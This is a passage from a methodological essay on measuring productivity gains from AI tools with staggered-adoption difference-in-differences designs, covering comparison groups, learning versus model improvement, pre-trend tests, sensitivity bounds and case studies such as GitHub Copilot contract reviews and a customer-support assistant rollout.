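Staggered-robust estimators correct the weighting but don't address selection. They all assume parallel trends, and their estimates are wrong if that assumption fails.

Selection can even make the methods disagree with one another. Take two of the invented cases from the previous section, both with a true effect of 10 per cent: the adopters who were already growing 1 per cent a month faster, and those who signed up after a month 10 per cent below normal. Suppose there are twelve months of data before adoption and enough never-adopters to pin down the month intercepts. The estimates for the sixth month after adoption would then be:

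| Reason for the bias | Starting from the last month before adoption | Imputation from all twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| Adopters already growing faster | 17.9% | 24.6% |
| Adopters sign up after one bad month | 22.2% | 11.0% |

The bad month hardly matters for imputation, because it is only one of the twelve months that determine a person's intercept. The faster growth biases the estimate more, because the average of the twelve months lies further back in time, which gives the groups longer to diverge. When two staggered-robust estimates differ by more than noise can explain, a reader should suspect a dip or a trend before adoption.

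### Never-adopters or not-yet-adopters

The researcher still has to choose a comparison group. It can include only never-adopters, or everyone who has not adopted AI by the month in question, which adds the not-yet-adopters.

Never-adopters are a stable comparison group because the same people can serve in it from the first month to the last, but they are often unusual. At the company that He and colleagues studied, 113 of the 564 developers in the main sample never used either coding tool. People who pass up a freely available tool for that long may have jobs that involve little coding, or may work on old code that the tool handles badly. Some may have left the company before trying it. Output may well fall in a person's last weeks at a firm, and if it does, the comparison group's output declines for reasons unrelated to AI and the estimate is too high. The label also depends on when the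 data end, because someone who first uses the tool a month later still counts as a never-adopter.

Not-yet-adopters probably resemble adopters more closely than people who never adopt, since they will make the same choice within months. Including them also enlarges the comparison group. But their output may be unusually low just before they adopt. If people tend to sign up after bad months, the comparison group will always contain some people having a bad month, which lowers its output and raises the estimate. People waiting for a licence may also be saving up work for it. Leaving people out of the comparison group for the last month or two before they start reduces both problems.

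In most rollouts, the broader group seems the better default if there is no sign of such a dip. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) takes this approach for open-source projects that adopt coding agents, combining later adopters with never-adopters matched on earlier activity. Researchers can also report the results for never-adopters alone with little extra work. If the two estimates differ clearly, parallel trends must fail for at least one of the groups, and the researcher should find out which one had the unusual months.

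### When almost nobody is left without AI

Staggered-robust estimators need someone without the tool in every period they cover. In the original two-team example, they can estimate only one effect, the early team's gain of 2 in period 2. By period 3 both teams have the tool, so neither shows what output would have been without it, and there are no untreated observations from which imputation could estimate that period's intercept.

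Once everyone has the tool, the standard regression still produces an estimate, because it assumes that the effect is the same in every period and so uses existing users in place of people without the tool. If a study covers a rollout that reached everyone and reports effects for its final months, a reader should ask whom it compared adopters with. The researcher should also drop people who already had the tool when the data began, because there are no earlier months to compare them with.

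A comparison group becomes unreliable well before it is empty. Suppose that people's changes in monthly output since the month before adoption have a standard deviation of 0.5 log points. The group's average change then has a standard error of 0.05 with 100 people left and 0.16 with ten left. The latter is larger than a 10 per cent effect, which is 0.095 log points. With so few people, one person's parental leave can change the result for the whole firm. The last few holdouts are also likely to be the least typical members of the original comparison group. This may be true of the 36 developers who still worked without AI after the last model release that He and colleagues covered.

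The researcher can end the analysis while a reasonable number of people still lack the tool, and accept having no estimate for later months. A sound estimate for those months requires the firm to keep some people off the tool for longer, and it has to decide that before the rollout is complete.

### Long horizons rest on early adopters

Every cohort's data end on the same day, so the earliest adopters have the longest record after adoption. If a study runs until December, people who adopted in January contribute estimates for every month up to the eleventh after adoption, while people who adopted in October contribute only up to the second. *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021) notes that Callaway and Sant'Anna's average for a given month after adoption includes only the cohorts observed for that long. The estimate for the eleventh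 month therefore covers only January's adopters.

This can make a falling effect appear to rise. Callaway and Sant'Anna illustrate the problem with three cohorts. The effect shrinks over time in every cohort, and the earliest adopters gain the most. The numbers below are invented and are for cohorts of equal size.

| | First period of use | Second period | Third period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest cohort | 9 | 8 | 7 |
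| Middle cohort | 5 | 4 | |
| Latest cohort | 1 | | |
| Average of available cohorts | 5 | 6 | 7 |

Each cohort's effect falls by 1 per period, but the average rises by 1 because the cohorts with small gains drop out of it. Anyone reading only the bottom row would conclude that people gain more from the tool with practice.

The overall average has a related problem. Averaging all six cells gives 5.67, but the earliest cohort fills three of them and so gets half the weight. Averaging within each cohort first and then across cohorts gives 4.5. Callaway and Sant'Anna prefer the second method when people chose when to adopt, since those who benefit most may also start first.

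Their solution for the path over time is to keep the same cohorts at every horizon. Using only the earliest and middle cohorts, the average effect is 7 in the first period of use and 6 in the second, which shows the decline correctly. However, this excludes the latest cohort and the third period from the results. Requiring a longer record extends the path but leaves fewer cohorts to estimate it from. A study that follows people for a full year may therefore describe only the enthusiasts who signed up in the first few weeks.

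## Separating learning from better models and calendar time

Following the same cohorts at every horizon prevents changes in the mix of cohorts from making an event-study curve rise. If the curve still rises, users may be getting better with practice, or the models may have improved. When an estimate compares people who started at different dates, another possible explanation is that early adopters gain more than late ones. The distinction between learning and model improvement matters to forecasters because gains from practice eventually level off, while a better model can help both beginners and experienced users.

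### Why a straight rise has no unique explanation

Let a be the month in which a person adopts the tool and t the current month, so that her experience is t − a. Suppose each month of experience adds l to her gain and each month of model progress adds m. Leaving aside the gain she starts with, the total is l(t − a) + mt. Now take any number k, add it to l, subtract it from m, and add ka for the adoption date:

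(l + k)(t − a) + (m − k)t + ka = l(t − a) + mt

The terms in k cancel for every person in every month, so every value of k fits equally well, however much data a researcher collects. The term ka is a difference between early and late adopters. Someone who starts a month later gains k more, regardless of her experience or the model.

The next table gives the gains of three invented cohorts, as a percentage of what they would have produced without AI.

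| | January | April | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January adopters | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| April adopters | | 10 | 13 | 16 |
| July adopters | | | 10 | 13 |

At least three explanations reproduce all nine figures exactly:

| Explanation | Points per month of experience | Points per month from better models | Points for starting a month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| All learning | 1 | 0 | 0 |
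| All better models | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Half of each | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

If the firm froze its model in October, the January adopters' gain would keep rising by a point a month if the growth came entirely from learning, and would stay at 19 per cent if it came entirely from better models. Every cohort started at 10 per cent even though the later ones had newer models, which points to learning only if the cohorts were equally well suited to the tool. If enthusiasts went first, newer models may have made up for later users being less suited to it.

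Okubo (2026), in *Panel Conditioning in Fixed-Effects Models*, proves a general version of this result for surveys that interview the same people repeatedly, where practice at being interviewed changes people's answers. Averages by start date and current date never reveal the straight-line part of the practice effect, but they can show where its slope changes. If people learn fast for two months and slowly afterwards, each cohort's curve bends two months after its own start, whereas a model release bends every curve on the same date. Using this difference requires cohorts that start in consecutive months and overlap for long enough. The effects must also be additive, which they are not if a better model changes how fast people learn.

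Assuming that learning stops would also determine the slope. If nobody improves after six months, any later rise within a cohort must come from better models. But evidence for such a plateau has to come from elsewhere, because a plateau and steady learning both produce a straight line.

### What calendar-month intercepts leave in

Month intercepts remove only changes that affect everybody. A better AI model affects only the people who use it, so its benefit stays in the estimated gain.

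Suppose equal numbers of people adopt a tool in each month from January to June. Everyone gains 10 per cent from the first month and nobody learns anything. In July a new model raises every user's gain to 15 per cent, and the study ends in December. Counted from each person's own start, the average gain is then:

| Months since adoption | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
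| Average gain (%) | 10.0 | 10.8 | 11.7 | 12.5 | 13.3 | 14.2 | 15.0 |

A single model release in July looks like six months of steady learning when results are plotted by months since adoption, because it reaches June's adopters in their first month and January's in their sixth. Plotting each cohort by calendar month would show the jump in July, so readers should look for that chart as well.

Without never-adopters, even the background trend can look like an effect of the tool. *Revisiting Event Study Designs* (Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess, 2021) gives an example with two cohorts whose output rises along parallel straight lines. The tool may do nothing while everyone's output grows, or the growth may consist entirely of effects that build up before and after adoption. An event study with a coefficient for every month cannot distinguish between these explanations. Some statistical packages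 drop an arbitrary intercept, which hides the problem and gives the estimates an arbitrary slope. Including never-adopters, or assuming that the tool has no effect before adoption, solves this problem but does not separate learning from better models.

### The early dip and the length of a study

People often work more slowly while they find out what a tool is good for. Suppose tasks take 10 per cent longer for the first two months and 15 per cent less time afterwards, with the same work to do each month. The average then depends on when the study stops:

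| Length of study | Average time per task, relative to no AI | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | (2 × 1.10 + 1 × 0.85) / 3 = 1.017 | 2% slower |
| 6 months | (2 × 1.10 + 4 × 0.85) / 6 = 0.933 | 7% faster |
| 12 months | (2 × 1.10 + 10 × 0.85) / 12 = 0.892 | 11% faster |

Each figure is a correct average for its period, but none equals the 15 per cent that an experienced user saves. In a staggered rollout, people have also had less practice than the length of the study suggests. If an equal number of people start in each of the twelve months, the average saving over all months of use is only 8 per cent.

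*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), a randomised trial by the evaluation group METR, found that AI slowed developers down and tested whether inexperience explained the slowdown. The slowdown was broadly the same at all levels of experience with Cursor, an AI code editor, up to 50 hours. This is evidence that the cause was not the lack of a skill people pick up in a few days. But someone who uses the tool ten hours a week reaches 50 hours in five weeks, so an initial dip in productivity lasting two months remains possible.

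Early enthusiasm can create the opposite pattern. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) examined open-source projects whose owners adopted an AI code reviewer. Contributors submitted more pull requests for the first few months, but the number eventually fell below the control group's. A study that stopped after three months could have missed the decline and reported only a gain.

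### Experienced users also started earlier

Comparing experienced and new users on the same date holds the available models fixed, but it can't separate learning from the adoption date. Anthropic (2026) made this comparison with conversations from one week in February 2026, using its chatbot Claude to judge whether each conversation succeeded. Users who had signed up at least six months earlier succeeded about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The gap was about 3 points within the same narrowly defined tasks and 4 after further adjustment for model, type of use and country.

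In data from a single week, a user with six more months of experience than another also signed up six months earlier. Anthropic acknowledges that early adopters may be more technical, and that people who signed up a year ago and then stopped using the product are missing from the data.

Such departures can raise average success substantially even if no user improves. *State of AI* (2026), which analysed the use of many models through the service OpenRouter, found that about 40 per cent of the people who began using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 were still using it in month five. Later cohorts kept a substantially smaller share. Suppose half of 100 new users succeed in 60 per cent of conversations and the other half in 80 per cent. If 10 of the weaker users and 30 of the stronger ones remain after five months, and their success rates haven't changed, average success rises from 70 to 75 per cent.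 That rise is as large as Anthropic's unadjusted gap.

People can also leave the firm. *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning*, a Stanford study of sales and support workers at a large technology firm, examines whether gains come from workers improving or from less productive workers leaving. The study is due to end in December 2026.

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot between April and September 2024 and compared the first and last quarters of each person's active days. Users' messages became 6 to 10 per cent more complex, and task completion rose by 0 to 2 per cent. The changes across the whole user base were about three times as large, and they came mainly from later joiners who behaved differently from the start. The completion measure is rough, since two human annotators agreed on only 62 per cent of the conversations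 they checked. People may also learn more from a tool they use at work every day than from a consumer chatbot like this one.

Later joiners brought more complex requests to Bing Copilot, whereas Claude's newer users seem to be more casual. Personal matters made up 44 per cent of the newest Claude users' conversations, compared with 38 per cent for those who had signed up a year earlier. Researchers therefore can't assume that early adopters are always more sophisticated.

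### The amount of use is a choice

Some studies compare output with how much people have used a tool and treat the slope of this dose-response curve as learning. But people with more work also use the tool more. Suppose a developer makes two AI requests for every task, and the requests save her no time. In a month with 10 tasks she makes 20 requests, and in a month with 20 tasks she makes 40. A regression of tasks on requests would give a slope of half a task per request, even though the requests did not increase her output.

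Accumulated use has the same problem. If a worker's workload grows during the year, her monthly output rises along with her running total of requests, even if she learns nothing. A separate intercept for each person doesn't remove this error, because workload changes from month to month. The error can also understate learning if people turn to AI mainly when they are stuck, because they then use it most in difficult months.

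Comparisons between heavy and light users are no more reliable. In Hicke and Tomlinson's data, differences between the two groups were about ten times as large as changes within individual users over time, and heavy users already behaved differently in their earliest conversations. The same caution applies to the curve for accumulated use at the company with the doubling target.

Time since access is usually a better measure of practice than the number of requests, because a busy month does not make it grow faster. A lottery for access also helps, and Dillon and colleagues used random access to Copilot to estimate the effect of regular use. But one lottery isn't enough to estimate how much each additional month of practice adds, because everyone who wins starts at about the same time and then chooses how much to use the tool.

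### When colleagues' AI changes the comparison group

Marx and colleagues explicitly assume that one person's use of AI leaves other people's output unchanged. But when some of a firm's staff adopt an AI tool, their colleagues may produce more, for example by copying useful methods, or less, because they lose time checking AI-written work.

| Effect on non-adopters | Estimated gain for adopters | Actual change in the firm's output |
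|---|---|---|
| +3% | About 7% | +6.5% |
| None | 10% | +5% |
| −3% | About 13% | +3.5% |

The estimated gain is largest when the firm benefits least. Spillovers can also look like learning. If the burden on non-adopters grows by one percentage point a month as the tool spreads, the estimated gain also grows by about a point a month, even though no user has improved.

*AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025) found signs of such a burden in open-source software after the launch of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Relative to other contributors, core contributors' submissions of code changes fell by 0.357 log points, or about 30 per cent. (The paper gives 42.9 per cent, which is the percentage change for a rise of 0.357 log points.) Core contributors also reviewed about 6 per cent more pull requests. They could use the assistant themselves, so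 they aren't a clean group of non-adopters.

Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing whole teams that start using the tool on different dates, provided the teams do little work for one another. The measured effect then also includes any help or burden that teammates create for each other by using the tool.

### Evidence that separates the three

If a firm records which model each person used in each month, a researcher can estimate a separate effect for each model. If a person's gain rises while they keep using the same model, a new release can't explain the rise. Comparing people who use different models on the same date is riskier, because people choose models to suit their work. Anthropic found that paying Claude users used Opus models for 55 per cent of computing and mathematical tasks but 45 per cent of educational ones.

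*Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed two years of logs from 400 developers who used AI and 400 who did not. The users wrote more code and also deleted more. But users gain experience while the tools improve, so even a two-year trend can't separate the two effects by itself.

Comparing studies from different years provides even weaker evidence. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) added programming studies from 2022 to 2025 to its average one at a time. The pooled gain settled at about 0.33 standard deviations, even though the models improved rapidly. But a running average responds slowly to new results, and the studies tested different people on different tasks.

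**Staged upgrades and outages.** If a firm gives a new model to some existing users a month before the rest, comparing the two groups measures the benefit of the upgrade. The firm should choose the first group at random, since it might otherwise pick its keenest users. Outages, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues used in customer support, show how people perform without the tool after months of practice with it. Someone whose unaided skills have faded may do worse during an outage than if she had never adopted AI.

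Keeping the tool at one version rules out model progress as a cause of improvement, and following the same people rules out differences between cohorts. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) held the model fixed in an online experiment with 1,893 people. Participants made at least ten attempts to reproduce an image with a randomly assigned image generator. Those using DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher on similarity to the target than those using the older DALL-E 2, a difference of about 0.19 standard deviations.

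The researchers then ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 3. This produced 51 per cent of the improvement, and they attribute the rest to people adapting their prompts to the better model. Prompts written for DALL-E 3 gave no detectable benefit on DALL-E 2. The model's share of the gain is therefore about half if the calculation upgrades the model first, but nearly all if it changes the prompts first. Neither division is uniquely correct, because the benefit of adapted prompts requires the better model too. The sessions lasted at most 25 minutes, so the experiment measured quick adaptation rather than months of learning at work.

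**Random start dates.** If start dates are random, early and late adopters are alike on average. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) used a similar idea at Google to study how people learn to notice or ignore search ads. It compared people who had long seen a changed system with people switched to it for a single day. Both groups saw the same system on the same day, so any difference came from their past exposure.

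The same comparison would work for AI. In this invented example, the firm chooses start dates by lottery:

| | Gain in March | Gain in September |
|---|---|---|
| Start in March | 10% | 19% |
| Start in September | | 14% |

Beginners gain 4 points more in September than in March, which measures the improvement in the models. In September, people with six months of practice gain 5 points more than beginners, which measures learning on the current model. These add up to the March starters' 9-point rise. The September comparison doesn't need a group without AI, so it still works after a rollout has reached everyone. A firm that runs a lottery for licences and later gives everyone access can make this comparison in the month when those who lost the lottery start.

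With many start dates, a researcher can average many such pairs. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects* (Simionato, Tonon and colleagues, 2026) gave more weight to the more precise pairs and, in simulations, produced confidence intervals half as wide as those from Google's method. In one of the paper's simulations, a change to a streaming service had almost no long-run effect on the clicks of users who stayed, but it lowered total clicks because it drove other users away. An AI study should therefore keep people in the group the lottery assigned them to, even if they stop using the tool. Late starters may also have learned from colleagues or used a chatbot at home, which would make the comparison understate the value of practice.

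## Testing the assumptions and finding adoption dates nobody chose

Most firms don't assign start dates randomly, so researchers usually have to argue that outcomes for adopters and the comparison group would have changed by the same amount without AI. The standard evidence is an event-study chart in which the coefficients before adoption are close to zero.

### What a flat chart shows

A flat line before adoption means the gap between the two groups was not visibly widening or narrowing. That counts against selection on trends, but parallel trends is an assumption about the months after adoption. It can hold before adoption and fail afterwards, or the reverse, as the documentation for did, a software package for staggered adoption studies, points out. A post on a World Bank blog argues that more months of earlier data make a flat line more convincing, because a difference in trends has had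 more chances to appear. Extra months help much less if people adopt because of something that happened the month before.

The bigger problem is that noise can hide an existing trend. In the earlier example, adopters' output was already growing 1 per cent a month faster, which adds about 7 percentage points to the estimate for the sixth month after adoption. The coefficient for six months before the reference month should then be about −0.06. With 300 adopters, 300 other people and a standard deviation of 0.5 log points in individual changes in output, its standard error would be 0.04. A test at the usual 5 per cent level would detect the trend only about three times in ten. Detecting it 80 per cent of the time would take around 1,100 people in each group, which is more than most firms' AI rollouts include.

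In *Pretest with Caution*, Roth (2022) found the same weakness in published economics. He identified 70 papers with event-study charts in three leading journals and could re-examine 12 of them. For each, he calculated how steep a straight-line difference in trends would have to be for the usual test to detect it 80 per cent of the time. The bias from such a trend was often about as large as the reported effect, and sometimes larger. None of the 12 papers discussed how steep a trend its data could rule out.

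### Why passing the test can make things worse

Studies that pass the test can be more biased than the average study with the same underlying trend. Every coefficient in the chart is a difference from the month before adoption. If adopters are on a rising trend, the earlier coefficients should be negative. But if adopters happen to have a poor month just before they start, those coefficients move up towards zero and the chart looks flat. The same poor month also raises every coefficient after adoption, which inflates the estimated effect.

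In Roth's calculations for trends that the test catches half the time, passing the test added up to 48 per cent to the bias in the average effect, and up to 103 per cent to the bias in the first period's effect. Refusing to publish studies that fail therefore removes some biased studies but leaves the remaining biased ones with more bias on average. Suppose half of all studies are unbiased and the other half have a bias of 10 percentage points. The test passes 95 per cent of the unbiased studies and 50 per cent of the biased ones, so biased studies make up 34 per cent of those published. If their bias stayed at 10 points, the average bias across published studies would fall from 5 points to 3.4. If passing raises their bias by 48 per cent, to 14.8 points, the average is 5.1, about the same as without screening.

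*In Defense of the Pre-Test* (Mikhaeil and Harshaw, 2025) accepts these criticisms but still recommends testing. Researchers decide in advance how much divergence is acceptable, then test whether the earlier divergence is below that level. If it is, they assume that the later divergence is no worse and widen the confidence interval to allow for it. If it is not, they report no estimate, as happened with one of three outcomes in the paper's reanalysis of a local government reform in Vietnam. The method so far covers only programmes that start for everyone on the same date, so it does not directly suit a staggered rollout.

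### How large a violation would overturn a result

Rambachan and Roth (2022), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, replace the pass-or-fail test with a range of possible effects. Let δₜ be the difference between adopters and the comparison group that would have built up by month t without the tool, measured from the month before adoption. Parallel trends sets δₜ to zero in every later month. Their first alternative limits how fast it can grow:

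|δₜ₊₁ − δₜ| ≤ M̄ × (largest month-to-month change in δ before adoption)

With M̄ = 1, the groups can diverge in each month after adoption by at most as much as they did in the worst month before it. Rambachan and Roth suggest this as a natural benchmark when a study has about as many periods before adoption as after.

Suppose a study estimates a gain of 0.12 log points, or about 13 per cent, in every month of use. Before adoption, the gap between the groups never changed by more than 0.02 log points from one month to the next. Leaving sampling noise aside, the possible effects are:

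| | M̄ = 0.5 | M̄ = 1 | M̄ = 2 | M̄ at which zero becomes possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month of use | 0.11 to 0.13 | 0.10 to 0.14 | 0.08 to 0.16 | 6 |
| Third month | 0.09 to 0.15 | 0.06 to 0.18 | 0.00 to 0.24 | 2 |
| Seventh month | 0.05 to 0.19 | −0.02 to 0.26 | −0.16 to 0.40 | 0.86 |

The first-month estimate would hold up under a violation five times as large as any seen before adoption. The seventh-month estimate would not hold up under one of the same size, because small monthly divergences add up over seven months. This is awkward for AI studies, where the later months are often the most interesting. The full method also allows for noise in the coefficients, which widens the ranges.

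Their second alternative suits trends that change slowly. It extends the pre-adoption trend into the months after adoption and lets its slope change by at most M each month. For the adopters who were already growing 1 per cent a month faster, the estimate for the sixth month after adoption was 0.165 log points. Extending the trend with a constant slope removes 0.07 and leaves 0.095, which is the true effect of 10 per cent. If M is 0.002, deviations from that trend can reach 0.056 over seven months, so the effect could lie anywhere from 0.039 to 0.151. The range includes zero once M reaches 0.0034, or about a third of a percentage point a month.

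Both rules use trends before adoption to limit the possible bias afterward, so neither can account for developers who change role in the month they adopt. If the two groups had followed exactly parallel trends until that month, the first rule would set the maximum bias to zero, whatever the value of M̄.

### Placebo dates and placebo outcomes

A placebo date is a false adoption date, earlier than the real one. The researcher removes all the months in which people had the tool and estimates the "effect" of the false date. An estimate clearly different from zero must have a cause other than the tool. But the test uses the same pre-adoption months as the event-study chart, and it cannot detect anything else that changed at the real date.

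Researchers can detect such a change with a placebo outcome, which is something the tool should not affect but a rival explanation would. If an assistant works only in written chats, for example, they can check whether agents also became faster on the phone. If they did, that would suggest new managers or extra training. In either kind of placebo test, an estimate near zero is reassuring only if it is precise enough to exclude an effect as large as the one the study reports.

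### Lotteries for start dates and for access

Random start dates remove the choice that all these checks try to detect. If a firm assigns the dates by lottery and people start when told to, differences before adoption can arise only by chance or because people prepare for a date they know is coming. The firm can limit this preparation by announcing each date shortly before it arrives. Since everybody eventually gets the tool, the result applies to everyone in the lottery, as long as people don't drop out because of the date they drew.

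Firms can randomise access to an AI tool more easily than its use. Dillon and colleagues randomised access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, asking each of the 66 firms to recruit at least twice as many workers as it had licences to allot by lottery. The firms started on different dates, but this did not cause the problems of an ordinary staggered rollout, because the analysis compared workers only within firms, where those with and without licences had the same start month. The data from before the lottery mainly made the estimates more precise, because workers differ a lot in how much email they handle.

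Even when access is random, workers decide how much they use the tool. Dillon and colleagues handled this with instrumented difference-in-differences, which divides the effect of access on the outcome by its effect on use. With this method, a weekly email saving of 1.3 hours per licence became 3.6 hours per regular user. The result depends on what counts as use. If use meant opening Copilot at least once, as nearly everyone with access did, the effect per user would be only about 1.4 hours.

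The email result appeared in the first month and persisted for the rest of the experiment. Workers answered about as many email threads as before, so they did not save time by replying to fewer people. Time in meetings did not change significantly, even though workers used Copilot most often in meetings. Dillon and colleagues suggest that a worker can change how she handles email without anyone else's agreement, while shorter meetings require colleagues to agree. For the median worker, only 12 per cent of close colleagues also had access to Copilot, so the experiment could easily have missed gains that require a whole team to change how it works.

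### Contract reviews scheduled before the tool existed

Without a lottery, a researcher can look for a schedule that affected when people adopted but was unrelated to their plans. In *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, Raymond and Dillon (2026) found one for GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that went on sale to large organisations in January 2023. They studied 5,414 multinational firms that employ about 38 per cent of American programmers. All the firms already used GitHub, a platform for storing and reviewing code, and 62 per cent had bought Copilot by mid-2025.

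In a simple comparison with other firms, adopters had 5.1 per cent lower technical hiring after adoption but 1.8 per cent more technical staff. Firms that later adopted AI had hired unusually fast in 2021 and slowed through 2022. The slowdown made AI appear to reduce hiring, while the people hired during the boom kept headcount high. Comparing the same firms before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 gave a larger contradiction, with hiring down by about 10 per cent and headcount up by about 7 per cent. In both comparisons the charts showed clear trends before the event, so in this case the ordinary check for earlier trends revealed the problem.

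Large firms rarely let developers install software on their own. Legal, security and purchasing staff have to approve it, and GitHub's regular contract reviews bring these people together anyway. Even before the coding assistant existed, the share of firms buying extra GitHub licences rose from about 10 per cent to 40 per cent around a review. Raymond and Dillon took each firm's next review date from GitHub's records for December 2022, the month before the launch. They used the imputation method to compare firms that had reached their review with firms that had not.

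After a year, a review had raised the share of firms with GitHub Copilot by 19.3 percentage points and lowered monthly technical hiring by 7.6 per cent. The hiring figure is an intention-to-treat effect, averaged over all the firms that had a review. Departures did not change detectably. For an average firm, with 823 technical staff, the fall amounts to about 16 fewer hires over a year, so headcount barely moved.

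### From the effect of a review to the effect of adoption

Most reviews did not change whether a firm had the assistant a year later. Some firms would have bought it anyway, and others still did not want it. If a review affects hiring only by leading firms to adopt, the whole fall in hiring must come from the firms it moved. Dividing the average fall by the share of firms moved gives the effect on those firms:

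effect of adoption = effect of a review on log hiring / effect of a review on adoption

Both parts have to come from the same version of the analysis. Raymond and Dillon report a monthly and a quarterly one:

| | Effect on log hiring | Effect on adoption | Ratio | Change in hiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly data, month 12 | −0.079 | 0.193 | −0.409 | −34% |
| Quarterly data, quarter 4 | −0.073 | 0.215 | −0.340 | −29% |

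The headline result, 29 per cent fewer quarterly hires among firms that adopted because of a review, comes from the second row, and the 7.6 per cent comes from the first. The division also has to use logs, because dividing 7.6 per cent directly by 0.193 would give 39 per cent, which is too high.

The quarterly ratio has a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.948 to 0.088 log points, or from a 61 per cent fall in hiring to a 9 per cent rise, so the data do not rule out zero. The effect of a review is just significant at the 5 per cent level for monthly hiring but not for quarterly hiring. Comparing jobs gives stronger evidence. Four quarters after a review, junior hiring into coding-heavy roles had fallen by 0.180 log points relative to junior hiring into other technical roles (standard error 0.053). Hiring of experienced staff showed no similar difference. A general hiring freeze would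 not easily produce that pattern.

### Were the review dates really unrelated to hiring?

The review dates were not random, so this design needs more defence than a lottery. Raymond and Dillon compared firms with reviews in the first half of 2023 to those with later ones. The two groups were similar in hiring, departures, industry and workforce make-up, but the early firms were larger by 0.24 standard deviations. GitHub's sales staff, who earned more commission on bigger contracts, had tended to sign the biggest customers early in the year, and the annual reviews fell in the same months. The size difference would bias the result if large and small firms were on different hiring trends, but allowing for separate trends by size and industry changed the estimates for technical hiring by at most 0.008 log points.

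Reviews might also coincide with annual budgets, which could reduce hiring regardless of AI. As a placebo test, Raymond and Dillon moved every review back a year, to before the launch, and found no significant effect. However, the test covers only two quarters after the false date. In the second, hiring was 0.033 log points lower, with a standard error of 0.028. The real estimate at the same point was a fall of 0.050, well within the placebo's margin of error, so the test does little to exclude a budget effect. Their placebo outcome, the hiring of accountants, is more useful because it covers the full year. It showed no decline after the real reviews, which counts against a firm-wide hiring freeze.

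The method also requires that firms did not act in anticipation of a review. Adoption rises before the review date, which would normally suggest that they did. But some rise was inevitable because many of the earlier months fall in 2022, when no firm could buy the assistant. To remove this effect, Raymond and Dillon looked only at months after the launch and at firms that had not yet adopted. About 4 per cent of these firms adopted each month, with no increase as the review approached and a sharp jump in the month it took place. Hiring also showed no clear trend before the review.

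The last requirement is that the effect on hiring depends only on whether a firm has the assistant, not on how long it has had it. This is harder to accept. Learning would break the condition, because a review can also bring forward a purchase that would have happened later in the year. Suppose reviews reach 100 firms. A year later, 20 have the assistant only because of the review, and the assistant has lowered their log hiring by 0.30. Another 30 would have had it by then anyway, but the review led them to buy it six months sooner, and the extra practice lowers their log hiring by a further 0.05. The average effect of a review is (20 × 0.30 + 30 × 0.05) / 100, or 0.075. The review changed the adoption status of only 20 per cent of firms, so the ratio is 0.075 / 0.20, or 0.375, instead of 0.30.

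Raymond and Dillon find ratios between −0.34 and −0.47 in each of the four quarters after the review. These ratios are consistent with an effect that does not grow with experience, but the intervals are far too wide to establish this. The 29 per cent is therefore best read as a rough estimate for firms that bought the assistant because of a review. Firms that bought it without one may have responded differently.

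### Hiring is not output

Even a precise estimate of the fall in hiring would not be an estimate of uplift. Raymond and Dillon set out the relation for a group of workers within a firm:

change in log labour needed = change in log total work + change in log share of work given to the group − change in log productivity

If AI makes developers 20 per cent more productive and the firm takes on 20 per cent more work, it needs as many developers as before, so hiring does not change. If senior engineers use the assistant to do work they used to delegate, junior hiring falls even if junior developers become no faster. Managers may also hire fewer people because they expect gains that have not yet arrived. A researcher who could match the same review dates to firms' merged pull requests would come closer to measuring uplift, but the estimate would still depend on the same assumptions about the reviews.

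## Customer support: a rollout decided by managers

Output is easier to measure in customer support than in medicine or coding. An agent answers a stream of similar questions, finishes most of them within an hour, and usually can't choose which one comes next. A developer who starts using AI can move to easier work at the same time, but an agent with an assigned queue has little chance to. Contact centres also routinely record their conversations, as MIT Sloan points out. Who gets an AI tool first is a separate matter, and in the best-known study of support work, managers decided it.

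*Generative AI at Work* covers 5,172 agents who answered technical questions for a large American company that sells software to small businesses. Most of them worked in the Philippines. The data run from September 2019 to June 2021 and include about 3 million chats, which lasted 40 minutes on average. Each chat went to whichever agent was free.

### How the assistant reached the agents

The assistant's developer built it on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and trained it further on past chats. The training data marked which chats had gone well and which agents were top performers, so that the suggestions would resemble what strong agents write. During a chat, only the agent saw the proposed replies and links to technical documents.

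After a small pilot in August 2020, most of the rollout took place that autumn and winter. Agents had to attend a three-hour online training session before getting access, and only two people taught these sessions. The company had also bought a limited number of licences. Managers chose who attended and when, and they spread each team across several sessions because training a whole team at once would have left customers waiting. The average share of a team with access rose from 5 per cent in October to about 70 per cent in January.

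If this account is right, the order within a team was close to arbitrary, which would make parallel trends believable. But the account comes from interviews with the AI developer's employees, not with the managers. It also explains when agents started better than it explains why 1,636 of them got a licence and 3,517 never did.

### Estimates from 10 to 29 per cent

The main outcome is the number of issues an agent resolves per hour, which averaged 1.97 among future users before they had the assistant. The headline gain of 15 per cent is one of several estimates in the paper:

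| Method | Effect on issues resolved per hour (standard error) | As a share of 1.97 |
|---|---|---|
| Regression with month and location intercepts | 0.469 (0.033) | 24% |
| The same, with an intercept for each agent | 0.371 (0.032) | 19% |
| The same, with intercepts for months on the job (main estimate) | 0.301 (0.033) | 15% |
| De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille's method | 0.219 (0.042) | 11% |
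| Callaway and Sant'Anna's method | 0.489 (0.059) | 25% |
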